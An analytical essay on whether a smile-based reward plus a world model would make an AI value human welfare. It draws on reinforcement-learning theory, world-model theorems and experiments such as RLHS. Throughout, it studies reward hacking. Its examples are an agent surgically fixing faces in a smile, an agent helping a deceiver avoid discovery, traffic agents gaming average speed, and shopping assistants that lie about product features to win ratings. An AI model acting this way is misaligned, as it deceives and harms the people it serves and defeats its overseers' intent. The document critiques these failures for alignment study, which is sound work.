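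Raising the discount factor gives more weight to the distant future but makes the agent even slower to learn about it. At γ = 0.9987, an agent that learns from one person at a time needs about a century to close half the gap.

In this example, the benefits of the walk begin the following week. Suppose the walk instead changes nothing visible for a year and then produces one big smile. Each update passes credit back by one week. The first time the agent watches such a year, only the final week gains value, and the second time, the week before it gains a little. Credit first reaches the week of the walk on the 52nd viewing, and it amounts to 0.1⁵² of the smile's value because each of the 52 updates multiplies it by α. About half of the credit has arrived after roughly 520 viewings. An agent that watches thousands of people, or replays its records of them, gets through those years much faster,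 but it still needs many updates.

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, proved that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct its early errors can grow exponentially with the delay between a cause and its reward. An alternative is to wait for the whole outcome and average over many cases, but then every chance event during the delay adds noise to the average.

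Arjona-Medina and colleagues address this by training a network to predict the total reward from a complete record of events, then crediting each event with the change it makes to that prediction. If the agent in the snack example is equally likely to choose either option, the prediction starts at 11.05. It rises to 11.6 if the agent chooses the walk, so the walk is credited with 0.55 on the day it happens. (These figures use the discounted totals from above, but *RUDDER* uses undiscounted ones.) They found that this method learned exponentially faster than temporal-difference methods on artificial tasks with delayed rewards. But the network trains only on finished records, so learning to predict lifelong happiness would require records that each take a lifetime to complete.

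### Rehearsing the future

In a 2002 paper, Hibbard proposed a different solution, in which a mind learns from simulated events. He noted that neuroscientists had identified a mechanism in animal brains that assigns credit correctly when the delay between an event and its reward is short and predictable. Delays in real life are often long and unpredictable, but in a simulation, a walk and the good health that follows it ten years later may be only moments apart, so the same mechanism can connect them. Hibbard gave the example of thinking through a chess game or a personal problem, and learning from the imagined events how to act in the real ones.

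A computer program had already done something similar. Around 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described Dyna, a design that learns from imagined experience in exactly the same way as from real experience. It repeats this loop:

1. The agent acts in the real world and observes the reward and the next situation.
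2. It updates its values with the temporal-difference rule.
3. It records what happened in its world model.
4. It picks a situation, imagines taking an action there, and applies the same rule to the result that the model predicts. It does this k times before it acts again.

Sutton tested Dyna in a maze on a 6-by-9 grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Without imagined steps, the agent learned one more move per trip, working back from the goal, so halfway through its second trip it knew only the last move. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, the agent had worked out good moves for much of the maze by that point, and it was usually following the shortest path by its fourth trip.

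If the agent in the snack example makes 100 imagined updates for each real one, and its model has the weekly scores right, it comes to prefer the walk in the second week rather than the 110th. Sutton's results therefore support Hibbard's claim that a learner with a model can assign credit across a delay that the same learner could not handle without one.

Simulation makes distant events easier to learn about but doesn't give them more weight. At γ = 0.8, even an agent with a perfect simulator offers the snack. The agent also needs some way to learn that fit people smile more, and any error in its model will carry over into its values.

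Zhu distinguishes two main ways that more recent systems use learned models. Some systems plan each time they choose an action. The agent tries out sequences of actions in its model, takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games, plans by searching a branching tree of possible futures. Other systems use their models to train in advance. Dreamer, a family of programs, generates imagined experience and uses it to improve a policy, which can then act without planning. Dreamer can also calculate how a small change in its behaviour would alter the predicted reward, and adjust its behaviour to increase that reward.

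Robotics researchers use the second approach to improve policies that already turn camera images and written instructions into movements, because imagined attempts take far fewer resources than real ones. Some recent systems, called world-action models, learn to predict the next observation and the next action together. These methods still follow Dyna's principle that an agent can learn from events that have not happened.

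The agent cannot observe real smiles in an imagined future, so it also needs an imagined reward. Zhu notes that this reward has to come from a learned reward predictor or some other evaluator, such as a model that judges images. In Hibbard's design, it would be a prediction of the recogniser's output. The agent's predictions would then repeat the recogniser's mistakes and add new ones.

### A third option

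If the agent could also fix the person's face in a permanent smile, as Yudkowsky imagined, that option would score 1.0 this week and every week afterwards.

| Choice in the first week | Score now | Score each later week | Return at γ = 0.8 | Return at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snack | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 10.5 |
| Walk | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 11.6 |
| Fix the face in a smile | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

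The calculation that favoured the walk over the snack now favours fixing the face, and by a much larger margin. More patience does not help, just as it did not with the drug that has no comedown. The fixed smile's lead over the next best option grows from 2.0 when γ is 0.8 to 8.4 when γ is 0.95, because a more patient agent gives more weight to later weeks, when the face will still be smiling.

Health also loses the value it had acquired. Suppose the agent cannot fix the face in a smile until next week. A walk now is worth 0.2 + 0.95 × 20 = 19.2, and a snack now is worth 1.0 + 0.95 × 20 = 20. The snack is better again, by 0.8, which is the difference in first-week reward. The face will smile whether or not the person is fit, so fitness no longer adds any reward. At most, the agent has a reason to keep the person alive, if the recogniser accepts only living faces.

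An agent without a model might never discover this option, because it would have to try it first. In another of Sutton's tests, three versions of Dyna learned a long route through a maze before Sutton opened a shortcut. Only one version found the shortcut, because Sutton had given it a bonus for actions it had not tried recently. The other two kept to the long route, and an agent that had settled on walks might likewise keep to walks. But a good enough model of muscles and nerves would predict the fixed smile before anyone had tried it. Hibbard's cure for short-sighted behaviour therefore also helps an agent find the fixed smile sooner.

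Hibbard was right that something is guaranteed here. If the agent's model is exact and its planning is optimal, the value of an action is the discounted total of the signal that it can expect afterwards. Suppose something raises the expected score by d₁ next week, by d₂ the week after, and so on, and the agent's later choices stay the same. Its value then rises by

γd₁ + γ²d₂ + γ³d₃ + …

Anything that raises the future signal therefore gains value in proportion to its effect, so something with twice the effect on smiles gains twice the value.

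The mathematics behind this is older than Dyna. Pignatelli describes the standard result that a full round of updates with the correct probabilities multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ. At γ = 0.95, 90 rounds reduce it to less than 1% of its original size, which a computer can do almost instantly in an example this small. Sutton says that the theory guarantees the best possible behaviour when the agent can store a separate value for every situation. Larger problems require an approximation, such as a neural network, to which the theory does not directly apply. *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming* calls the capabilities of these approximations a significant limitation.

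The guarantee covers a good deal of what Hibbard hoped for. Hunger, illness and loneliness all show in people's faces sooner or later, so an agent with a good model would come to value food, health and company as long as it had no easier way to produce smiles. But the guarantee does not cover things people value that leave no trace in the signal. Suppose the person has a close friend who lies to them so well that they will never find out. Most people would rather have an honest friend, but the person's weekly score is 0.6 with either one, so both friendships are worth 12 at γ = 0.95 and are equal at every other discount factor too.

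Hibbard could fairly reply that lies are usually discovered. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the person finds out next week, after which their score stays at 0.4 and the value of their situation is 8 instead of 12. The lie now lowers the expected value by 0.95 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.38, so the agent has a reason to act. Persuading the friend to be honest would recover the whole 0.38, but so would helping the friend lie better. Because the score drops only when the lie is discovered, the agent learns to prevent discovery.

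The agent might not represent the lie. MuZero and Dreamer both plan with a compressed description of the situation. Dreamer learns to reconstruct its observations from that description, which can encourage it to keep details that don't affect the reward. MuZero learns only what helps it predict rewards, values and good moves. Zhu calls a description *control-sufficient* if an agent using it can do as well as one with access to the entire history. If the agent's reward is the smile score, a description that leaves out whether the friend is honest can be control-sufficient.

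### Values that outlast the reward

So far the agent has worked out the value of health from the smiles it predicts. This value lasts only as long as the prediction. If the recogniser breaks and outputs 0 from now on, and the world model includes this fact, then every plan has a return of 0 and the agent immediately has no reason to prefer a walk.

A value function behaves differently, because it stores the results of past learning. Suppose the agent can now choose between a snack and a walk every week, has no model, and relies on its stored values of 12 for "fit" and 10 for "unfit". When the recogniser breaks, the agent keeps choosing walks. Each week without reward lowers the value of "fit" by 0.5%, so it falls below 10 only in the 37th week. The agent then switches to snacks, whose stored value is out of date because the agent has not tried them since the recogniser broke. If the developers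 have turned off learning, as they often do when they release a system, the preference for walks never fades.

For those 36 weeks, the agent protects someone's health and receives no reward for it. From the outside, this looks like valuing health for itself, which is the most promising part of the example for anyone who hopes that elaboration produces lasting values. But a value function also stores values that have stopped being useful. Sutton let Dyna learn a short path through a maze for 1,000 steps, then blocked that path and opened a longer one. One version, which stored its habits separately from its values, was left with a habit that no longer led to reward, and it earned almost nothing in the next 2,000 steps. Two other versions found the new path after about 800 steps.

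Storing values also doesn't specially protect health, because an agent that once tried fixing the face in a smile would store a high value for that too. Most capable systems combine stored values with values computed by search. MuZero, for example, searches a limited number of moves ahead and uses a stored estimate for everything beyond. Such an agent could have a stored preference for health and still find the fixed smile in its search.

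Hibbard expected machines to develop some values in their own interest, such as a wish to make their simulations more accurate. He thought these would be safe because they are "derived from and hence subordinate to human interests". By his own reasoning, the derived values of health, family and freedom are subordinate to the smile score, so they cannot protect anyone if the score stops tracking happiness.

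### How much must a capable agent know?

Richens and colleagues proved that a capable, far-sighted agent must have a world model, and worked out how accurate that model must be. In their proof, a goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent has to succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best agent reaches a goal half the time, this agent must reach it at least 45% of the time.

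An outsider can extract the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose the outsider wants to know how likely a walk is to lead to a smile. They ask the agent to go on 100 walks and to commit, with its first action, to one of two goals: at most k of the walks lead to a smile, or more than k do. A competent agent commits to the more likely goal, so the outsider raises k until the agent switches. If it switches at around 60, the outsider can infer from its behaviour that the probability is about 0.6.

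If P is the true probability, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07. With n = 1,001, it is at most about 0.02. So an agent that can handle longer goals must have a more accurate model, even if it fails fairly often. But for a rare event with P = 0.01, the bound at n = 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the event's probability.

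An experiment also tested this in a small simulated world with 20 situations and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply to them. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which fits human life badly because death and some operations on the face can't be reversed. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole situation, that the world's probabilities never change and that the agent does not choose at random. The theorem proves that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a model, but not that the agent uses a model to plan. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that an earlier theorem by two of the same researchers also leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the model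 internally.

Several papers from 2026 relax these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, by Santiago Cifuentes, extends the result to agents that see only part of the world and agents that act partly at random. The proof requires goals about the real state of the world, which an agent can achieve without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, even the best possible agent need not know the world behind its observations. Hibbard's reward is the output of a recogniser, which is something the agent observes. An agent that excels at producing high scores must know a lot about what leads to them, but the proof does not show that it must know much about the person's life.

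Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent does well on average, and shows that an agent with a partial view of the world must also have a memory that keeps track of what it cannot currently see. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) is also about what an agent must keep from its own history. To connect a smile in December with a walk in July, an agent needs some record of the walk. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between situations its goals never test. Honest and dishonest friends are an example, if both lead to the same smiles.

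Nayebi also proves that knowing how likely each result is after each action is not generally enough to determine what would have happened to the same person if the agent had acted differently. The agent can still plan next year's walks, but when it assigns credit, it may be unable to tell whether last year's walk caused a particular smile or the person would have smiled anyway.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that real agents are good at some things and bad at others. They prove that an imperfect agent that decides by its current situation alone cannot keep its failure rate below a fixed limit on goals of every length. They can guarantee only that the agent is accurate about particular steps that its goals depend on. For a step that succeeds half the time, with goals of up to 100 parts and a failure rate of 5%, the error is at most about 0.02. Elsewhere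 the agent can be completely wrong and still succeed. An agent that reliably produces smiles might therefore know accurately how people respond to jokes and compliments but have no idea what happens to those people when they are alone.

All of these results are about agents with many goals, and Hibbard's agent has one reward. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out how much the best behaviour for a single reward reveals about the world. If an observer starts with no idea how the world works, and the agent always takes the same action in the same situation, the answer is exactly

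n log₂ m bits,

where n is now the number of situations and m is the number of actions. For a world with 20 situations and 5 actions, that comes to about 46 bits. A full description of the same world needs 1,900 separate probabilities. The agent may know much more than its behaviour reveals, but doing one job perfectly does not prove that it does.

Of the premises behind Hibbard's claim, these theorems most strongly support the one about the model's accuracy. They show that a capable agent with varied, long-range goals must have an accurate model of the common events its goals depend on. The work on planning shows that credit can reach distant causes if the discount factor is high enough. Neither body of work bears on whether the recogniser tracks happiness, whether the causes of a high score are the things people value, or whether the agent will still care about people when it could take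 control of the score. Harwood and colleagues get the same 46 bits for any reward that distinguishes between situations at all, so an agent that maximises frowns would reveal as much about the world as one that maximises smiles.

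## How the accuracy of the world model changes what is valued

The agent that came to prefer walks to snacks had an exact model of how each would affect the weekly smile score. A real agent has to estimate these effects. At γ = 0.95, a walk is worthwhile only if 19 times its weekly benefit exceeds the 0.8 lost in the first week, so the benefit must be more than about 0.042. The true benefit is 0.1, but an agent whose model puts it at 0.04 will hand out snacks, even though it has the same discount factor and reward signal as the first agent.

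### Errors that grow with the horizon

World models usually predict one step at a time. To look a year ahead in weekly steps, the agent predicts next week, treats that prediction as if it had happened, predicts the week after, and so on for 52 steps. A mistake about the first week becomes part of the starting point for the second. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the speed of growth depends on a number L, the most by which one step can magnify a difference between two situations. If each step adds an error of at most ε, the total after H steps is at most

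ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the prediction error can reach 0.16 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 50. With L = 0.9 it never exceeds 0.1, because old mistakes shrink at every step. Human lives probably contain both cases. A wrong guess about how someone slept on Monday hardly affects predictions for Friday, but a wrong guess about whether a quarrel will end a marriage affects predictions for years.

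*SmallWorlds* (2025) found both patterns in simple simulated worlds. One of the four models it compared had a low error over short periods, but the error grew exponentially as it predicted further ahead. The other three deteriorated less. On a task with a spinning object, errors fell over time, probably because the object came to rest.

The *simulation lemma* converts errors in a model into errors in value. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first proof to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002. For rewards between 0 and 1, the error in the value of any fixed policy is at most

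ε_r/(1 − γ) + γε_p/(2(1 − γ)²).

Here ε_r is the largest error in a predicted reward. ε_p is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of every possible next situation, taken for the situation and action where that sum is largest. The sum counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it ends up, so ε_p = 0.01 means that the model misplaces at most 0.5% of the probability at each step. With this ε_p, γ = 0.95 and ε_r = 0, the bound is 1.9, which is larger than the walk's true advantage of 1.1 over the snack. An agent using this model may therefore still choose the snack, even though the model places at least 99.5% of the probability correctly each week.

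An error of 0.01 in the predicted rewards would add only 0.2 to the bound. A wrong reward prediction affects one week, while a wrong prediction about the person's situation affects every week that follows.

The figure of 1.9 is slightly too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof lets the model misplace another 0.5% of the probability at every step forever, which eventually adds up to more than all of it. They instead track how much of the predicted and true distributions must still overlap. In this example, the overlap is at least 77% after a year and at least 7% after ten years. Their bound, which they prove nobody can improve, is

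1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_r)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_p/2)).

It gives 1.74 here, about 9% of the highest possible return. For an agent with γ = 0.9987, which gives a smile ten years away half the weight of one today, the same weekly error can distort the return by up to 79% of the maximum. Hibbard's argument depends on the agent being patient, which also makes its values more sensitive to mistakes in its model.

These are worst cases, but an ordinary error is enough to rank the snack above the walk. Suppose the model wrongly gives fit people a small chance each week of never smiling again. The snack is valued above the walk once that chance exceeds about 0.53%, or 1 in 190.

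### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

A planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted return, which may be high because the plan is good or because the model overrates it. Choosing a plan because the model overrates it is called *model exploitation*. Suppose a hundred plans are each worth 11, and the model rates 99 of them correctly but rates the last at 14. Its average error is only 0.03, but the planner picks the overrated plan every time and gets 3 less than predicted.

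*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. The paper proves that when an agent can mix its actions in any proportions, every imperfect model has such a pair, unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. The problem remains even among policies that are nearly the best.

Some reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also works out how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Suppose a designer will tolerate reversals of up to g, meaning that the model and the real world never disagree about a pair of policies by more than g each. If the model misplaces at most a fraction δ of the probability at each step, the agent is safe as long as 1/(1 − γ) is no greater than

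[(1 + g) + √((1 − g)² + 4g/δ)]/2.

For g = 1.1 and δ = 0.005, the limit is 15.9 weeks. An agent with γ = 0.95 has a horizon of 20 weeks by this measure. For the limit to reach that horizon, the agent's model could misplace at most about 0.3% of the probability.

The gap between predicted and actual returns varies a good deal. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners for a simulated robot moving to a goal. Their predictions were too high by about 2.1 on average when they planned 10 steps ahead, and by about 2.5 at 30 steps. But the researchers had trained the robot's value estimates to lean high, which explains much of this, and they found no evidence that their main planner exploited the model more than ordinary sampling did. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small gaps on a task that involves swinging a jointed pendulum upright.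 It suggests the gaps were small because the agent plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step after checking the real situation. Replanning can also help with choices that can be revised, such as offering someone walks, but it can't undo an irreversible one, such as an amputation.

### Ensembles, penalties and short rollouts

To limit the damage, designers can train an *ensemble*, a group of models that learn from the same data but start from different random settings. Where the models disagree, they probably had little relevant data to learn from, and the designer can subtract a penalty from the predicted reward. Designers can also use short *rollouts*, or imagined sequences of events, so that errors have less time to compound.

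In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) tested all of these on simulated robots that learn to run, hop and walk from recordings alone. Their standard design used 100 models and no penalty, and it stopped a rollout only when the models' predictions differed more than they did anywhere in the recordings. The table shows the results of changing one feature at a time. A score of 0 is roughly random behaviour, and 100 is roughly expert.

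| Design | Average score on 12 tasks |
|---|---|
| Standard | 80.1 |
| 20 models | 71.6 |
| 5 models | 65.9 |
| Light penalty for disagreement | 80.4 |
| Heavy penalty for disagreement | 57.4 |
| Rollouts stop slightly sooner | 69.6 |
| Rollouts stop much sooner | 22.5 |

The larger ensemble clearly helped. The effect of penalties depended on the task, and on one hopping task a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The result for short rollouts contradicts the usual advice. When a rollout ends, the agent relies on its stored value estimate for everything afterward, and without penalties those estimates were far too high. Longer rollouts, often of several hundred steps, relied less on the estimates. A model can also predict many steps at once, so that it does not use its own output as input. The survey *World Models* reports that one such model did 44% better than one-step models on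 the same family of tasks.

A penalty for uncertainty would also partly protect against the permanent smile. Nobody has undergone the procedure, so the models' predictions of its results would differ and the agent would avoid it. The agent would avoid a promising new vaccine for the same reason. Ni and colleagues show this with a choice between two options, only one of which appears in the recordings. An agent with a heavy penalty keeps to the familiar option even if the other is better. The protection disappears once the models learn enough about faces to make similar predictions about the procedure.

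### How well current models predict people

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict events in text, reports that current models can predict single steps with about 99% accuracy in some text games. Accuracy falls sharply when models must predict many steps in a row, especially in open-ended settings.

People are harder to predict. Li and colleagues describe a comparison of 31 simulated users with 451 real people, in which many of the simulations were too polite and forgiving. An agent that practised on them might learn to underestimate how much people mind things. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) asked several recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, to predict someone's mental state and behaviour through a series of events. Their accuracy generally fell as the series went on, though the paper's own method stayed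 more accurate.

Hibbard's agent has to predict years ahead, and forecasts of real lives that far ahead are poor. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, used information about American children from birth to age 9 to predict 484 facts about them and their families at age 15. They trained up to 15,160 models for each fact. Most of the facts were not very predictable, and even for the most predictable facts, the elaborate models typically did little better than a very simple model. In an earlier contest using the same survey, hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that the best entries explained about 23% of the variation in material hardship, 19% in school grades and at most 6% in each of the other four outcomes.

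Better data help somewhat. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026), Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues ran a contest to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. The best entry that used survey data identified 66% of the people who had a child, and 91% of the people it picked out had one, for a combined score of 0.76. The researchers estimated that chance in conception and pregnancy limits any forecast on that data to a score between 0.86 and 0.94. A simple model that used only people's stated intentions to have children scored 0.64, so much of the available accuracy came from those intentions.

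Larger language models may not close the gap quickly. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict Americans' survey answers in 2019 from their answers in earlier decades. The best model was right 65% of the time. The researchers estimate that gaining another five percentage points would take more than 1,000 times as much computing power, and that accuracy would level off at about 77%. They tested only models with up to 70 billion parameters and no extra training in reasoning, so today's leading systems may do better. Performance on many of the shorter-term tasks, such as predicting opinions and choices in experiments, improved much faster with scale.

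Lives may still be predictable in principle. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that the first contest supports only the conclusion that predictions from the data usually available are likely to be poor. To choose the walk, the agent only has to know that walks help on average, and Ziems and colleagues note that language models can already forecast the average effects of many social-science experiments. But an agent that knows only averages will treat everyone of the same type alike. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that simulations of particular people were 74.8% accurate when they used detailed personal data and 74.6% accurate when they used only demographic facts, compared with 62.9% for random answers.

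### Causes and companions of health

A model can predict well and still be wrong about what would happen if the agent intervened. Suppose an agent watches 100 fit people, 80 of whom own running shoes, and 100 unfit people, 20 of whom do. Fit people score 0.6 a week and unfit people 0.5, as before, and the shoes don't affect the score. Owners average 0.58 and everyone else averages 0.52. The agent can use shoe ownership to predict smiles, but if it treats the 0.06 difference as an effect of the shoes, it will value them at more than the 0.042 a week that justifies giving up a snack. It will then give shoes to people who won't use them.

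Fitness leads people both to own shoes and to smile, so shoes and smiles are correlated even though neither causes the other. This is called *confounding*. More observations of the same kind would make the estimate of 0.06 more precise but wouldn't remove the confounding. Neither would a large ensemble, because all of its members learn from the same people and give similar estimates. The agent could test whether shoes cause smiles by giving shoes to people chosen at random, but it can't ethically assign divorce or brain surgery that way.

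Medical researchers have made this mistake. Observational studies had suggested that women who took hormones after menopause had far less heart disease than others. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial of 16,608 women, reported about 29% more coronary heart disease among those who took a common combination of hormones. The results differed partly because the women who chose hormones in the earlier studies already tended to be healthier and better off.

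The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) requires a useful simulator both to predict what usually comes next and to respond correctly when the agent changes an action. A simulator can do one of these well and the other badly. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) compared simulated respondents with real ones in a set of experiments. In the experiment where the simulations best predicted how individuals differed, they got the direction of the experimental effect wrong. In another, they closely matched the average effect but revealed almost nothing about individuals.

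Even a correct estimate of an action's effect on a proxy can mislead. Medical researchers often measure a *surrogate outcome*, such as blood pressure, in place of the result that patients care about, such as survival. After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled only patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. Debra Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The drugs reduced a real predictor of death, yet they killed people. Similarly, smiles may accompany a good life, and an action may reliably make people smile without making their lives better.

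People also change their behaviour when someone starts to act on measurements of it. Economists call a version of this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that policies based on past patterns can fail because people adapt to the policy. If an AI gives extra help to people who frown, some people will learn to frown, and a model trained on frowns from before the AI arrived will misclassify the new ones.

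### When a better model makes things worse

Suppose engineers remove every error from the model, so that it predicts the smile score perfectly, even for actions nobody has tried. The agent will then never misjudge which plan brings more smiles. But *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that, if the agent can mix its actions freely, any two reward functions will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they agree on every ranking or one of them rates all policies the same. This holds even when the agent knows exactly how the world works. A perfect model therefore makes the agent better at finding whatever scores highest, without bringing the smile score any closer to human welfare.

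The procedure that fixes a face in a smile has a return of 20 at γ = 0.95 if it works. Suppose that if it fails, the person never smiles again and the return is 0. A walk has a return of 11.6, so the agent will choose the procedure if it thinks the chance of success is above 11.6/20, or 58%. If the agent's model puts the chance at 70% when it is really 30%, a more accurate model would stop the agent from operating. But if the model puts the chance at 50% when it is really 90%, the error protects the person, and a more accurate model would lead the agent to operate.

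A more accurate world model helps people when the most effective way to raise the signal is to improve their lives. That is more likely when the agent has limited powers, when faking happiness is difficult or soon fails, and when the recogniser draws on many kinds of evidence over a long time. For example, a more accurate model predicts the comedown after a drug. Accuracy does harm when manipulation raises the signal more than anything the agent could do for people's welfare. Knowledge that helps an agent improve lives often also helps it manipulate people. An agent that studies muscles and nerves to design better exercise also learns how to hold a mouth in a smile.

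I know of no experiment that improves only an agent's world model and measures how much more the agent manipulates its reward. The nearest evidence is *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt, which compares weaker and stronger agents. In one test, agents controlled some of the cars in a traffic simulation and were rewarded for high average speed, although the real aim was short journeys. Agents with small neural networks merged cars onto the motorway sensibly. Past a certain network size, the behaviour changed abruptly, and agents kept cars waiting on the slip road so that the traffic already on the motorway could go faster. This raised the average speed but made journeys longer.

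An agent that looks after people could follow the same course, much as Yudkowsky warned in 2003. While it cannot yet perform the procedure, each improvement to its model makes it better at choosing walks, food and company. Its designers could infer little from the resulting gains in people's health about what it will do once it can perform the procedure.

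## Feedback given on the spot compared with feedback on simulated outcomes

Hibbard's answer to the drug example was that a world model would turn a desire for immediate happiness into a concern for lasting happiness. The closest experimental test of this so far is a small one in *RLHS* (2025), which used language models that advise shoppers. Liang, Hu and colleagues trained one assistant on how satisfied people were right after talking to it, and a second on how satisfied they were once a simulation had shown them the results of its advice.

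The research started from *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, a standard way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and developers train the chatbot to write replies that this model scores highly. People usually judge a reply as soon as they have read it. But the value of advice depends on what happens when somebody follows it, so a person rating advice has to forecast the outcome, and the chatbot's reply could have influenced that forecast.

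### Foresight and hindsight

Liang and colleagues define two ways to value a conversation. In a slightly simplified form,

foresight value = the sum over s of b(s) × U(s, z, θ)

hindsight value = the sum over s of P(s) × U(s, z, θ)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as one where a certain television has the right screen. U is the discounted total reward the person can expect from that state, z is their state of mind after the conversation, and θ is their preferences. The foresight and hindsight values differ only in the probabilities they use. The foresight value uses b(s), what the person believes after talking to the assistant, while the hindsight value uses P(s), which comes from a world model that has not seen the conversation.

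Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the assistant admits that nothing fits, the customer leaves and the value is 0. If it lies and the customer becomes 95% sure that a set has 8K, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so training on immediate ratings favours the lie. With an accurate world model, the hindsight value of the lie is −1, because the simulated customer buys a set without 8K.

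The world model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If it wrongly gives the television a 20% chance of having 8K, the lie is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is still worse than honesty. The designers leave the conversation out of the simulator's input, so nothing the assistant says can raise that estimate. The assistant therefore gains nothing by raising the customer's hopes above what the simulated outcome supports.

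Feedback on simulated outcomes gives only a limited guarantee of honesty. If the world model puts the chance of 8K above 50%, selling the television earns more reward than honesty does, so the assistant has a reason to lie. Training could also teach the assistant which products the simulator overrates, much as planners learn to exploit errors in their models. And a customer who rates the service after seeing the outcome still remembers the conversation, so the assistant's charm may still affect the rating.

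The simulation also has to run for long enough. If it stops after N steps, then even with perfect predictions it can misjudge the difference between two policies by up to

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward)/(1 − γ).

For the agent that chose between a walk and a snack, with γ = 0.95 and weekly scores between 0 and 1, a one-year simulation can be off by up to about 1.3, which is more than the walk's advantage of 1.1. A two-year simulation can be off by up to 0.09.

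### An assistant that can lie about televisions

The experiments covered advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses, with ten categories in each, such as laptops or Italian restaurants. In every scenario the customer had one firm requirement and chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The assistant could see the table of features, with some entries blank. The customer could see at most the prices and had to ask about everything else.

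The assistants were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, judged the service and acted as the world model. For each type of advice, the researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons in which the simulated customer dealt with two assistants and chose the better one. The customer chose straight after the conversations in the ordinary version, but in the version with *partial hindsight* it first made a purchasing decision and learned whether the purchase met the requirement.

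The researchers then measured how well customers did, regardless of what they said about the service. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought something unsuitable scored −1. A customer who bought something suitable scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.8. The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, trained with a method called PPO. The satisfaction scale runs from −1 to 1.

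| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| On the spot | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A score of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something that lacked the feature they asked for, and they were almost perfectly satisfied with the service. In one case, a customer wanted an 8K television, but all three sets were 4K. The assistant trained on immediate feedback said two of them were 8K, and the customer bought one for $1,021. The assistant trained with hindsight said none was suitable, and the customer left.

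The last row tests whether the method still works when the simulator is sometimes wrong. Llama-2-7B predicted outcomes less accurately than the 70B model, but using it still removed most of the harm. This is encouraging for Hibbard's proposal, in which the AI would also have to rely on its own world model. But Llama-2-7B only had to predict whether a product had a particular feature, which is easy. Forecasts of people's lives are much less accurate, and nobody has run the same test with a simulator that inaccurate.

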